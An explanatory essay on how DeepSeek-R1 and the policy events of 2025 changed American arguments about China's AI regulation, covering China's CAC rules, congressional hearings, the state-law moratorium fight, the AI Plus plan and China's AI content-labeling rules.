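# How DeepSeek and the events of 2025 changed the US debate over China's AI regulation

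## What Americans said about China's AI rules before DeepSeek, 2021 to 2024

China has had binding national rules on artificial intelligence since 2022. The United States passed no comparable federal law in this period, and when American politicians, executives and researchers talked about China's rules, they were usually arguing about whether regulating AI at home would let China overtake the United States. The race argument is that it would. The constraint argument is that China's own rules, its censorship and its shortage of advanced chips hold it back, so the United States can regulate without being overtaken. The compatibility argument, rarer at the time, is that China regulates AI heavily and competes anyway, so a country can do both. All three were in print before January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones. Its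 release changed how strong each argument was.

### The regulator and its rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, writes and enforces most Chinese AI rules. According to the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it grew out of an office of the Communist Party's propaganda department and draws its authority from a commission that Xi Jinping chairs. It came to AI regulation from its original job of controlling what people read online. Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that information control was central to all three main AI regulations. In early meetings with companies, CAC officials reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that company staff resorted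 to metaphors.

The first regulation took effect in March 2022 and covers recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what appears in a news feed or a shopping app. Party leaders had worried since 2017 that ByteDance's apps were setting the public agenda instead of them, so the regulation requires platforms to adjust lists of trending topics by hand to match government priorities. The drafters also added protections for delivery workers scheduled by algorithms, limits on price discrimination, and a right for users to turn recommendations off. They created the algorithm registry, which both later regulations reuse. A company whose algorithm can sway public opinion has to tell the government how it trained the algorithm and on what data, and include its own security assessment. Sheehan found that some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app.

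The second regulation, in force since January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", a term that the technology company Tencent popularized as a milder name for deepfakes. Providers must conspicuously label generated content that could mislead people, register users under their real names, and file with the registry. Regulators finished the text on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The regulation technically covered most generated text too, but its drafters had faked images and voices in mind, and the CAC decided that it needed another regulation.

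The April 2023 draft of that third regulation would have required providers to guarantee that both their training data and their models' output were "true and accurate", which no developer of large language models (the text generators behind products like ChatGPT) knew how to do. The final text, the Interim Measures, came out in July and took effect on 15 August 2023. Henshall (2023) reported Sheehan's list of the main changes in *How China's New AI Rules Could Affect U.S. Companies*, and Zhang later went through the two versions article by article.

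| | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All uses of generative AI | Services offered to the public; research and internal business use fall outside |
| Training data | Provider must ensure truth and accuracy | Provider must take effective steps to improve truth and accuracy |
| Illegal output | Provider must retrain the model within three months | No three-month deadline |
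| Users who break the rules | Provider must suspend or end their service | Provider may warn them or limit functions |
| Promotion of AI | None | Clauses that encourage AI development |

Sheehan attributed the retreat to a weak economy and to an unusually open debate in which academics, government advisers and companies concluded that the draft could stifle the industry. Zhang added a bureaucratic reason. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but six other agencies co-signed the final text, including the ministries whose job is to promote technology. She took this as a sign that the camp favoring development had won.

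Providers still had to "adhere to core socialist values", as Fortune (2023) reported, and any public service able to influence opinion still had to register its algorithm and go through a security assessment before launch. In March 2024, a national standards committee published a technical document that made it clearer what passing the assessment involved. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as the yardstick for the assessment. Companies use it to assess themselves and regulators use it as a reference, according to CSET's English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

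The vetting starts with the training data. An October 2023 draft told companies to blacklist any source in which more than 5 percent of the content was illegal or inappropriate, the newsletter Geopolitechs reported in *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. To vet the model, the company keeps a library of forbidden keywords, a bank of test questions, and a second bank of questions to check what the model refuses to answer. At least 90 percent of the model's answers to the sampled questions must be free of all 31 listed risks. The test is demanding but allows some failures, unlike the April draft, which required output to be true and accurate.

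### The race argument

American executives were warning about Chinese competition before China had any AI rules to speak of. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. (Transformer is a publication on AI policy, and the article is openly critical of the people it describes.)

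Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, applied the point to AI regulation in general. In a 2021 interview he suggested waiting "until something bad happens" before making rules, and added, "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." The newsletter Navigating AI Risks quotes the remark in *Regulate or Compete*. It was a poor description of China in 2021, when regulators were in the middle of a campaign against technology firms that wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value. They had halted the share sale of the finance company Ant Group in November 2020, and the CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021.

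Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body. In its final report of March 2021, the commission drew a different lesson from Chinese competition and asked for funding, starting with a "modest down payment" of $40 billion. By May 2023, Schmidt's argument against regulation no longer relied on competition with China. He said on television that government rules are "always written in a restrictive way" and that he preferred an agreement among the leading companies, as reported in Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023).

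Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for AI regulation at a Senate hearing in May 2023, but used China as a reason to keep it narrow. He warned that regulation could slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he proposes licences for the most powerful models, defined either by the computing power that goes into them or, better in his view, by what they can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects would be exempt. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017, while seeking billions in government funding, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of task). One official later concluded that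 this was a sales pitch.

The argument reached a wider public in 2024, during the fight over California's SB 1047. The bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators, on the ground that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The slogan would have been true only if the bill noticeably slowed American developers and Chinese developers faced a lighter burden. The second condition is hard to reconcile with the Interim Measures, which already required companies to test public chatbots before launch and satisfy the state. Those requirements mostly concerned forbidden content, though, and not the dangerous capabilities that worried SB 1047's supporters.

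Some politicians instead cited the rivalry with China as a reason to regulate AI sooner. When Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced his own plans to regulate AI in 2023, he called China's rules a wake-up call and warned against letting an adversary "write the rules of the road". Sheehan cited Schumer's warning as an example of Americans using the Chinese regulations as a political prop. He wrote that other commentators dismissed the regulations as irrelevant because the Communist Party can disregard its own rules.

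### The constraint argument

*Regulate or Compete*, written in 2023 while China's generative AI rules were still a draft, was an early argument that the American lead was large enough to make room for guardrails "even if it stifles innovation". Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made the fullest version of the argument that June, with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* in Foreign Affairs. Their case rests on several premises, some of which have held up better than others.

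They began with the gap between Chinese and American language models, which Chinese researchers had told them was at least two or three years. WuDao 2.0, a 2021 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had made headlines with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it pooled the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. The search company Baidu had launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with only recorded demonstrations. This was reasonable evidence for mid-2023, if a little thin, but not all the evidence showed Chinese models behind. An earlier study of Chinese language models for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, noted that Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record on SuperGLUE, an English-language benchmark. Jordan Schneider of the Center for a New American Security told Henshall that September that Chinese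 chatbots were "maybe GPT-3 level", which he did not think was far behind.

The three also argued that China depended on other countries' work. Chinese teams largely reproduced and adjusted research from abroad, they wrote, like a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. Of the Chinese models they had studied, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese ones. This premise answers the race argument most directly, because if Chinese labs depend on American advances, slowing American progress would also slow China's. But the cycling comparison also implies that China would stay close behind, and it doesn't rule out China overtaking the United States later.

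The third premise was that censorship weakened Chinese models. Nobody could control exactly what a language model would write, and the penalties for a political mistake in China were severe, so companies blocked far more than they needed to. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models weren't even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine might evoke 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher who had spent a year studying AI governance in Beijing, told Henshall that filters and aggressive fine-tuning left the chatbots "significantly watered down".

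Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford University, went further than Toner, Xiao and Ding, who saw censorship as one handicap among several. He predicted that because of censorship, Chinese language models as a whole were unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT", according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. There was reason to doubt this well before DeepSeek-R1. Schneider pointed out in 2023 that American companies had found it easier than they had feared to keep chatbots within acceptable limits, and he expected Chinese companies to face much the same task. By the middle of 2024, ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* had found the leading Chinese models close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger the censors.

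The last premise was that the rules themselves were onerous. As evidence, Toner, Xiao and Ding cited the deep synthesis regulation, which required providers to "dispel rumors" spread with their products, and the April draft, which would have required verified training data. Within six weeks of their article, the CAC had dropped the harshest parts of that draft.

Zhang's 2024 paper is the most thorough challenge to this premise, and it covers both the text of the rules and how officials applied them. On 31 August 2023, two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, the CAC cleared a first batch of providers (eleven by her count, eight by Henshall's). By January 2024 more than 40 models and applications had approval. Lawyers told her that many companies now only had to register their assessments with a local CAC office. She found no case in which the authorities had used the new rules to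 hold a Chinese AI company liable for an AI-related infringement, and she argued that the regulations worked largely as a signal to investors and officials that Beijing wanted the industry to grow. She concluded that lenient regulation might give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones, but with a higher risk of accidents.

She does not deny that compliance costs rose or that content control remained serious. Such leniency also depends on official goodwill. Huang said that the CAC enforces its rules when it wants to, and that companies know "the hammer" is there. Approval counts leave out the work that went into each application and the products companies never tried to launch.

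If Zhang is right, the constraint argument loses one of its supporting claims, but its conclusion could still hold. Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that carefully designed rules need not slow innovation, doubted that new American rules would, and objected to the Chinese approach because it was heavy-handed. They also acknowledged that Chinese AI might start to do better. Their case was most vulnerable to a narrowing of America's lead over China, because their promise that America could regulate from a position of strength depended on that lead lasting.

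Sheehan had already made a version of the argument that did not assume China's rules would cripple its AI companies. "We should not count on these regulations absolutely smothering China's AI ecosystem," he told Henshall in September 2023, sixteen months before R1. Chinese companies would probably be competitive despite a heavy regulatory burden, which suggested to him that American companies could carry some burden too. This is the compatibility argument. Zhang's findings weaken it too, because if China enforces its heavy rules only lightly, its companies' success is weak evidence that heavy regulation does no harm. The argument was also still a forecast in 2023. Schneider estimated that the chatbots Beijing had just approved were about as good as GPT-3, and Sheehan could not cite a Chinese model that matched the best American ones.

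## How Washington read DeepSeek-R1 in 2025

DeepSeek, a spin-off from a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. A week later, people in the field were talking about little else. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, Dean Ball (2025), then a researcher at George Mason University, explained that this was because R1 was the first model from any company to match o1, which OpenAI had shown the previous September. R1 equalled o1 or came close on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and programming.

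R1 and OpenAI's o1 are both "reasoning" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train such models by giving an ordinary language model problems with checkable answers and rewarding it for getting them right. With enough training, the model starts to check and correct its own steps. OpenAI had kept its method secret, and many observers assumed that foreign competitors were years away from finding it. DeepSeek found a similar method within months and made most of it public. It described the training in a detailed paper and released R1 as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters and run it. o1 cost 27 times as much as the cloud version of R1.

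R1 had caught up with the best reasoning model the public could use, which was a slightly smaller achievement than catching up with OpenAI. OpenAI had announced a better model, o1's successor o3, but had not released it.

### The $5.5 million figure

The training cost that made R1 famous, about $5.5 million, was DeepSeek's figure for V3, the December 2024 language model on which it built R1. In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying roughly 2.79 million hours of computing time on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Ball pointed out that this leaves out the cost of buying the chips, building a data center and hiring the staff.

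The figure also leaves out the cost of everything that failed. At a House hearing transcribed by Tech Policy Press, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later compared it to the cost of the one clinical trial that worked. He believed DeepSeek's number for that single training run but guessed that the whole effort had cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. According to the best reporting he knew of, the company had about 50,000 Nvidia chips.

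Investors took a week to react. On Monday 27 January, with DeepSeek's app at the top of Apple's download chart, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and US stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value. If good models needed far fewer chips than investors had assumed, the companies selling chips and building data centers were worth less.

### The first reactions

That same Monday, Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries" (Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). The remark was about competing harder, not about regulation. He also thought cheaper AI might be good news.

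David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's "AI and crypto czar", connected DeepSeek-R1 to regulation. He wrote on X that Trump had been right to rescind Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which he said "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* carried the post. Those two sentences sum up the race argument, but neither holds up well when checked.

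Biden's order, signed in October 2023, mostly directed federal agencies to study AI and manage their own use of it. Its heaviest demand on companies was that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. It did not require approval before a model's release, and OpenAI released o1 while it was in force. Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office, a week before the market crash, so Sacks used R1 to justify a decision that had already been made.

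China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies, as Meyer pointed out the next day, so "Obviously not" was wrong. Those rules mostly concern political content, but the Interim Measures require companies to pass a government assessment before launching a chatbot, which Biden never required of American companies.

Sacks also attributed some of DeepSeek's progress to distillation, or training a model on another model's output. He told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, according to Fortune (2025). If he was right, DeepSeek progressed partly by learning from an American product, which had nothing to do with Biden's order. In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, he put the remaining American lead at three to six months.

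In Congress, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, blamed DeepSeek's progress on Biden's AI policies, which he said had "impeded" American leadership for four years. Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) reported his complaint but noted that Biden had also restricted chip exports to slow China down. Other senators were unsure whether to believe the news. The Democrat Mark Warner asked whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says", and the Republican John Cornyn relayed a suggestion that China might be lying.

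Ball made a more careful case against regulation. He worried about the roughly one thousand AI bills that analysts expected in state legislatures that year, and did not blame any existing American rule for R1. One bill, in Texas, would have created an AI regulator with sweeping powers. He thought many of the bills resembled the European Union's AI Act and would impose heavy paperwork on developers and their customers. This was a forecast about future laws, so the timing of R1 can't refute it, but R1 isn't evidence for it either. Ball joined the White House that spring and helped write its AI Action Plan.

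### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance gave the administration's first big speech on AI at a summit in Paris on 11 February. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Most of his remarks on regulation concerned Europe, though people have often read the speech as a response to China. In Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), he criticizes two EU laws by name, the Digital Services Act on online content and the GDPR on personal data, and asks "our European friends" to be more optimistic. He also warned about authoritarian regimes that steal AI and use it for surveillance and propaganda, but Mobile World Live noted that he never named China.

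*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, made the connection to DeepSeek and argued that autocracies would fill the gap if regulation hobbled Western technology companies. The Paris summit was an awkward setting for contrasting a regulating West with an unregulated China. More than 60 countries signed a declaration on responsible AI there, including China, according to *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). The United States and Britain refused. The declaration was only a pledge, so signing it placed very little burden on Beijing.

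OpenAI explicitly cited competition with China in its March comments on the White House's planned AI Action Plan, writing that DeepSeek showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It asked for federal preemption, which would exempt AI companies from state AI laws if they voluntarily worked with the federal government. It also asked for the right to train on copyrighted material, arguing that Chinese developers would do so anyway. OpenAI would benefit from both policies regardless of what China did.

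### The House hearing of 8 April

A House science subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive" on 8 April. Its chairman, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, said in his opening statement that the United States could not risk burdensome regulation while competitors like China were "racing ahead with fewer constraints".

This was false for public chatbots when he said it, because all three of China's AI regulations were already in force. The United States still had no federal equivalent, and Trump had rescinded Biden's order. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, one of the broadest in any state, was not due to take effect until 2026.

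Obernolte could have defended the narrower claim that DeepSeek could train R1 without asking anyone, because the Interim Measures exempt research. He also cited a test in which DeepSeek's model was the worst of those tested at blocking information about biological weapons, and complained that Chinese safeguards covered Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs instead. That is a fair criticism of what China regulates, but no federal law required American developers to block information about biological weapons either; they did it voluntarily.

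Two witnesses mentioned Chinese restrictions later in the hearing, though neither corrected the chairman. Allen told another member that Chinese regulations on politically sensitive topics shaped both DeepSeek's app and the downloadable model. Adam Thierer, R Street's technology policy specialist, said that "for all of the restrictions that Chinese AI operators face", smaller Chinese entrepreneurs had a lot of leeway.

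### Thierer's change of view

Thierer's testimony matters because he had told Congress something quite different ten months earlier. On 4 June 2024, he assured the Joint Economic Committee that American AI companies were "still in the lead" (Thierer, 2024). Had a Chinese company beaten the Americans to the first big generative AI system, he wrote, the United States would have faced a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the country in 1957.

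In April, Thierer (2025) opened by admitting he was "as stunned as all of you" at how fast China had caught up, and said the Sputnik moment he had feared had arrived. He saw R1 as only the start. Within two months, Alibaba had announced a version of its Qwen model that outperformed R1, Tencent had followed with its T1 model, and a startup had launched an AI agent called Manus.

He was right to change his mind about the gap, and he was one of the few who did so publicly. But he had also lowered his standard for a Sputnik moment, which in 2024 had meant a Chinese company making an advance first. R1 came out after OpenAI's o1. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told the same hearing that the comparison was incomplete, because Soviet rockets had been ahead of American ones, while DeepSeek's models still lagged.

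Thierer drew three lessons about Chinese intentions. Beijing understood that AI was the most important general-purpose technology of the era, that it would influence culture and speech around the world, and that spreading cheap AI quickly served both ends. He then gave Congress eight recommendations:

- embrace open-source AI
- secure diverse energy supplies
- attract foreign talent
- balance copyright and privacy rules
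- preempt the nearly 1,000 pending state and local AI proposals or put a moratorium on them
- make federal agencies review policies that might hamper AI
- give agencies the resources to handle new problems, especially in cybersecurity
- defend free speech

He had already asked for much of this in June 2024, when he thought America was safely ahead: a moratorium on new AI regulation, preemption of state laws, a review of federal policies and openness to foreign talent. In both statements he warned, in nearly the same words, that "fear-based policies" would mean that "China wins". He favored the same policy before and after America lost its lead, so R1 can't have been what persuaded him of it. His main reason was the internet of the 1990s, when Congress and the Clinton administration chose light rules and American companies went on to dominate. At the hearing he invited members to name Europe's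 leading digital companies and answered "silence" for them.

Others at the hearing took R1 as support for different policies. Allen and Fist wanted stricter export controls, which Thierer thought could not contain China. Allen also wanted binding rules against the worst risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons, and softer guidance for the rest. Democrats blamed the administration's cuts to research funding and its dismissals of government scientists. Obernolte agreed with Thierer about preemption but said Congress "can't preempt something with nothing" and would first have to write a federal framework.

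### From the hearings to the state laws

Sam Altman, who had asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, testified before Cruz's committee on 8 May. Cruz asked him how a European-style system of prior approval would affect America's chances in the race, and Altman said it would be disastrous. He wanted one light federal framework and said it would be hard to comply with 50 sets of state rules. OpenAI's business had grown a great deal since 2023, so R1 is at most part of the reason he changed his position.

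House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget reconciliation bill. On 21 May, after the provision had cleared committee, Thierer (2025), in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, told a House subcommittee that the moratorium would help Americans "compete against China". He quoted Brett Guthrie, the chairman of the full committee, who said that the way to beat China was not to "regulate like Europe or California regulates". The House passed the bill the next day by 215 to 214.

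The race argument did much worse in the Senate. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to the moratorium, mainly because states would lose the power to protect their own residents. Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money to fit the rules for budget bills. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, agreed with him on a weaker five-year version and then backed out. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted with the majority once they had lost.

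The administration then acted without Congress. In its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published on 23 July, the White House told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, but also promised not to interfere with prudent state laws. The plan responded more directly to DeepSeek by supporting American open-weight models and ordering tests of Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

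In the autumn, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. Trump signed an executive order on those laws on 11 December. A president can't cancel state laws by order, so he told the Justice Department to challenge them in court, the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones, and his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The order's stated reason is that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win the AI race (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Sacks told an interviewer in January 2026 that with "1,200 different AI laws in the states" America could lose the race. Totals of that size normally count bills, most of which never become law.

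### Did R1 support the race argument?

R1 refuted the premise that China was years behind, which the constraint argument of 2023 had relied on heavily. By the spring of 2025, people who disagreed about nearly everything else estimated that Chinese models were months behind American ones. Sacks said three to six months. Fist said about six months for models, though perhaps two years for hardware. Allen thought that DeepSeek in December 2024 had reached the level American companies reached in the middle of that year.

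A model's quality is very weak evidence about the rules its developer works under. A strong model could come from a country with light rules, from one that enforces heavy rules gently, as Zhang had argued China does, or from one whose heavy rules apply at a stage that matters little for capability. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the regulations and how officials apply them. Sacks and Obernolte inferred from China's fast progress that its rules were light, but the regulations China had enacted were not light.

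There is also little sign that American rules let China close the gap. Sacks and Cruz blamed Biden's policies without naming a model that the order had delayed. Most of the state measures that worried Ball and Thierer were still bills in January 2025, so they can't have slowed training runs in 2024, except perhaps by making investors nervous, and investors do not seem to have been nervous. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the full House science committee, told the April hearing that private investment in American AI had reached $109.1 billion in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. Thierer added that the ratio had averaged about four to one over the previous decade. America's lead in investment was therefore growing while its lead in models shrank. DeepSeek's own methods, its stock of American chips and possibly distillation are more likely reasons the gap narrowed.

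R1 did strengthen the race argument in one respect. A rule that delays American models by six months would leave most of a three-year lead intact, but it could erase a six-month lead. This is a good reason to ask how much delay any proposed rule would cause. The delays will vary a lot. Reporting the results of safety tests a company has already run takes little time, while waiting for a license might take months.

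But anyone who thinks regulation decides the race also has to explain how DeepSeek succeeded under China's rules. Thierer, Vance and Guthrie all used Europe as their example of regulation harming a technology industry, and none of them explained why China's rules had not done the same to China's. The claim that those rules were too light to matter needs evidence, and if they were heavy, regulation matters less than the race argument assumes. This problem remained in July 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 prompted Sacks to make his case again. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) summed up his point as a warning against building "approval gates that Beijing will never walk through", although Beijing already had an approval process of its own, mainly to screen for forbidden content.

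## What China did in 2025: the AI Plus plan and the labeling rules

On 26 August 2025, the Chinese government published a plan to spread AI through nearly every part of the economy. Six days later, new rules took effect requiring companies to label what their AI generates. China was promoting and controlling AI at the same time, while American politicians arguing about DeepSeek mostly treated the two as alternatives.

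### AI Plus

AI Plus takes its name from Internet Plus, a campaign that China started in 2015. Premier Li Qiang announced AI Plus in his annual report to the legislature in March 2024, and party leaders endorsed it at their economic conference that December. For more than a year it had little content. In July 2025, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described it as "more like a policy meme" than a policy, a slogan that helped officials and companies raise money for AI projects. Liaoning province, for example, responded with a plan to build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

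The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the details a month later in its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which CSET has translated in full. Such "opinions" are instructions to ministries and local governments. The document covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The projects range from crop breeding and factory software to virtual teachers and help with medical diagnosis. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, coordinates the work.

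The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and reach 90 percent by 2030. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* applies these percentages to the integration of AI into the six fields, but in the translation they refer only to devices and agents. The State Council didn't explain whether it meant a share of people, companies or products sold. Its examples of smart devices include AI phones, computers, cars and watches, so China could get much closer to the targets just by people replacing their old phones.

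Ministries and cities have added funding and more specific targets. In January 2026, the industry ministry and other agencies called for 1,000 industrial AI agents and three to five general-purpose industrial models by 2027, as American Affairs reports. Many cities pay part of the cost of renting computing power. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, gives companies one million yuan for making a model open source and five million yuan for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry.

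The State Council dealt with risk mainly in the last two of the plan's 14 points. It told officials to improve AI laws and ethical codes, and to "optimize" the security assessments and filings that companies already complete, which could mean making them stricter or easier. It also asked for safeguards against opaque models, false output and biased algorithms, and for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Unlike the adoption targets, none of these measures has a deadline. In another part of the plan, the State Council asked for more use of AI in policing the internet, so some of the AI use it promoted is a means of control.

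One point of the plan is about improving models, mainly through basic research, new architectures and more efficient training, and another calls for better chips and very large computing clusters. The plan never mentions artificial general intelligence. It also doesn't mention competition or the United States, as American Affairs noted, although the White House had published a plan called *Winning the Race* a month earlier. These omissions are only weak evidence that China isn't racing toward general AI, because the Chinese plan is about adoption and a government can pursue other goals elsewhere.

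Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2023 that adoption was a weakness for China. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's adoption of AI isn't as great as Washington fears*, he argued that China lagged far behind America in using comparable technologies, such as cloud computing and industrial software. In 2025 the State Council asked for progress on both, which suggests that it saw the same problem.

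It is harder to tell whether China has fixed the problem. By April 2026 it had 602 million users of generative AI, more than half of its internet users, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). But Ding was talking about businesses, and people using chatbots is weak evidence that factories have changed how they work. Official enthusiasm could also inflate the numbers. Singer and Sheehan found state-owned companies and local governments rushing to install DeepSeek's models, partly because officials wanted to look competent and attract investment. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) described AI Plus as "Big deal; results unknown" at the end of the year, which was a fair verdict.

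### Who must label what

The labeling measures fill in the details of the deep synthesis regulation, which had given companies little guidance on what a label should look like. The CAC published a draft in September 2024 and issued the final version with three other agencies in March 2025. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) provides an English translation. A national standard issued at almost the same time specifies exact sizes, positions and file formats. It was China's first mandatory national standard on AI, according to Zilan Qian's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study for the Oxford China Policy Lab.

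There are two kinds of label. An explicit label is a mark that people can see or hear. An implicit label is a tag in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored inside a file. Only content that might confuse the public needs an explicit label, but the standard's list of typical cases includes chatbots, voice imitation, face swaps, and image, music and video generators, so the exception is narrow. All AI-generated content needs an implicit label. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates the requirements for explicit labels:

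| Content | Explicit label |
|---|---|
| Text | A notice that AI generated or synthesized the text, or a superscript "AI", at the beginning, middle or end |
| Image | A written notice at an edge or corner, with letters at least 5 percent as high as the image's shortest side |
| Audio | A spoken notice, or the Morse code for "AI" (short-long, short-short), at the beginning, middle or end |
| Video | A written notice at an edge or corner of the opening frame, with letters at least 5 percent as high as the frame's shortest side, for at least two seconds |

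A chatbot can display a permanent notice on the screen instead of marking every answer. For all four kinds of content, the implicit label records whether AI made the content, which service made it, which platform last published it, and a reference number from each.

Companies may also hide a digital watermark in the content itself, but they don't have to. A watermark is harder to remove than metadata. Yu Yonghe, who runs the CAC bureau responsible for technical rules, explained the choice in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). He wrote that watermarks would have been too difficult for many small websites and that recording every platform that had carried a file would have cost too much.

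The measures give duties to four groups:

- Services that generate content add the labels and include information about their labeling when they file with the CAC.
- App stores ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check their labeling documents.
- Platforms check uploaded files for metadata, add their own visible notices, and give users a way to declare AI content.
- Users declare the AI content they post.

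Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label, or give other people the tools to do so.

### An example: one video from creation to upload

Suppose someone uses a Chinese app to generate a video of a flooded street, 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. The app puts "AI-generated" in a corner of the opening frame. The letters must be at least 54 pixels high, which is 5 percent of 1,080, and stay on screen for two seconds. In the metadata, the app enters the value 1, meaning that AI generated the video, along with its own name and a unique number. No platform has published the video yet, so the app also enters itself as the publisher.

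The user can ask for a copy without the visible label. The app may provide one if its terms make clear that the user is responsible for labeling the video, and it must keep a record for at least six months. Qian points out that the metadata stays in the file either way.

The user then uploads the video to Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and is supposed to declare that AI made it. Douyin reads the metadata, finds the 1, and displays a notice that the video is AI-generated. It also records its own name and reference number in the file.

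Metadata is easy to lose, however. Taking a screenshot, converting a file or exporting it from editing software can remove it. If the flood video arrives without metadata, there are three possibilities:

- The user declares it. Douyin adds a notice that the video may be AI-generated, and the value in the metadata becomes 2.
- The user doesn't declare it, but Douyin spots the label in the corner or other signs of AI. The notice then describes the video as suspected AI content, and the value is 3.
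- The user doesn't declare it and Douyin notices nothing. The video goes up without a label.

In the last case the user has broken the rules, but Douyin may not have. Qian describes detection as a platform duty, while Yu wrote that the system leaves it optional because many platforms would struggle to do it. The measures specify what platforms must do after they detect AI content but set no standard for how much they must detect.

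### Compliance and enforcement

Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) reported that DeepSeek, Douyin and other large AI companies introduced labels or detection tools in the first days of September 2025. Zhipu's chatbot added a disclaimer to text that users copied from it.

Yu reported that after four months the main AI services had labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and that platforms such as Douyin and Weibo had added notices to more than 220 million. In an official survey one month after the rules took effect, 76.4 percent of internet users had noticed more labels and 60 percent found them useful. These figures don't measure how much AI content went unlabeled, which matters most if the goal is to stop deception.

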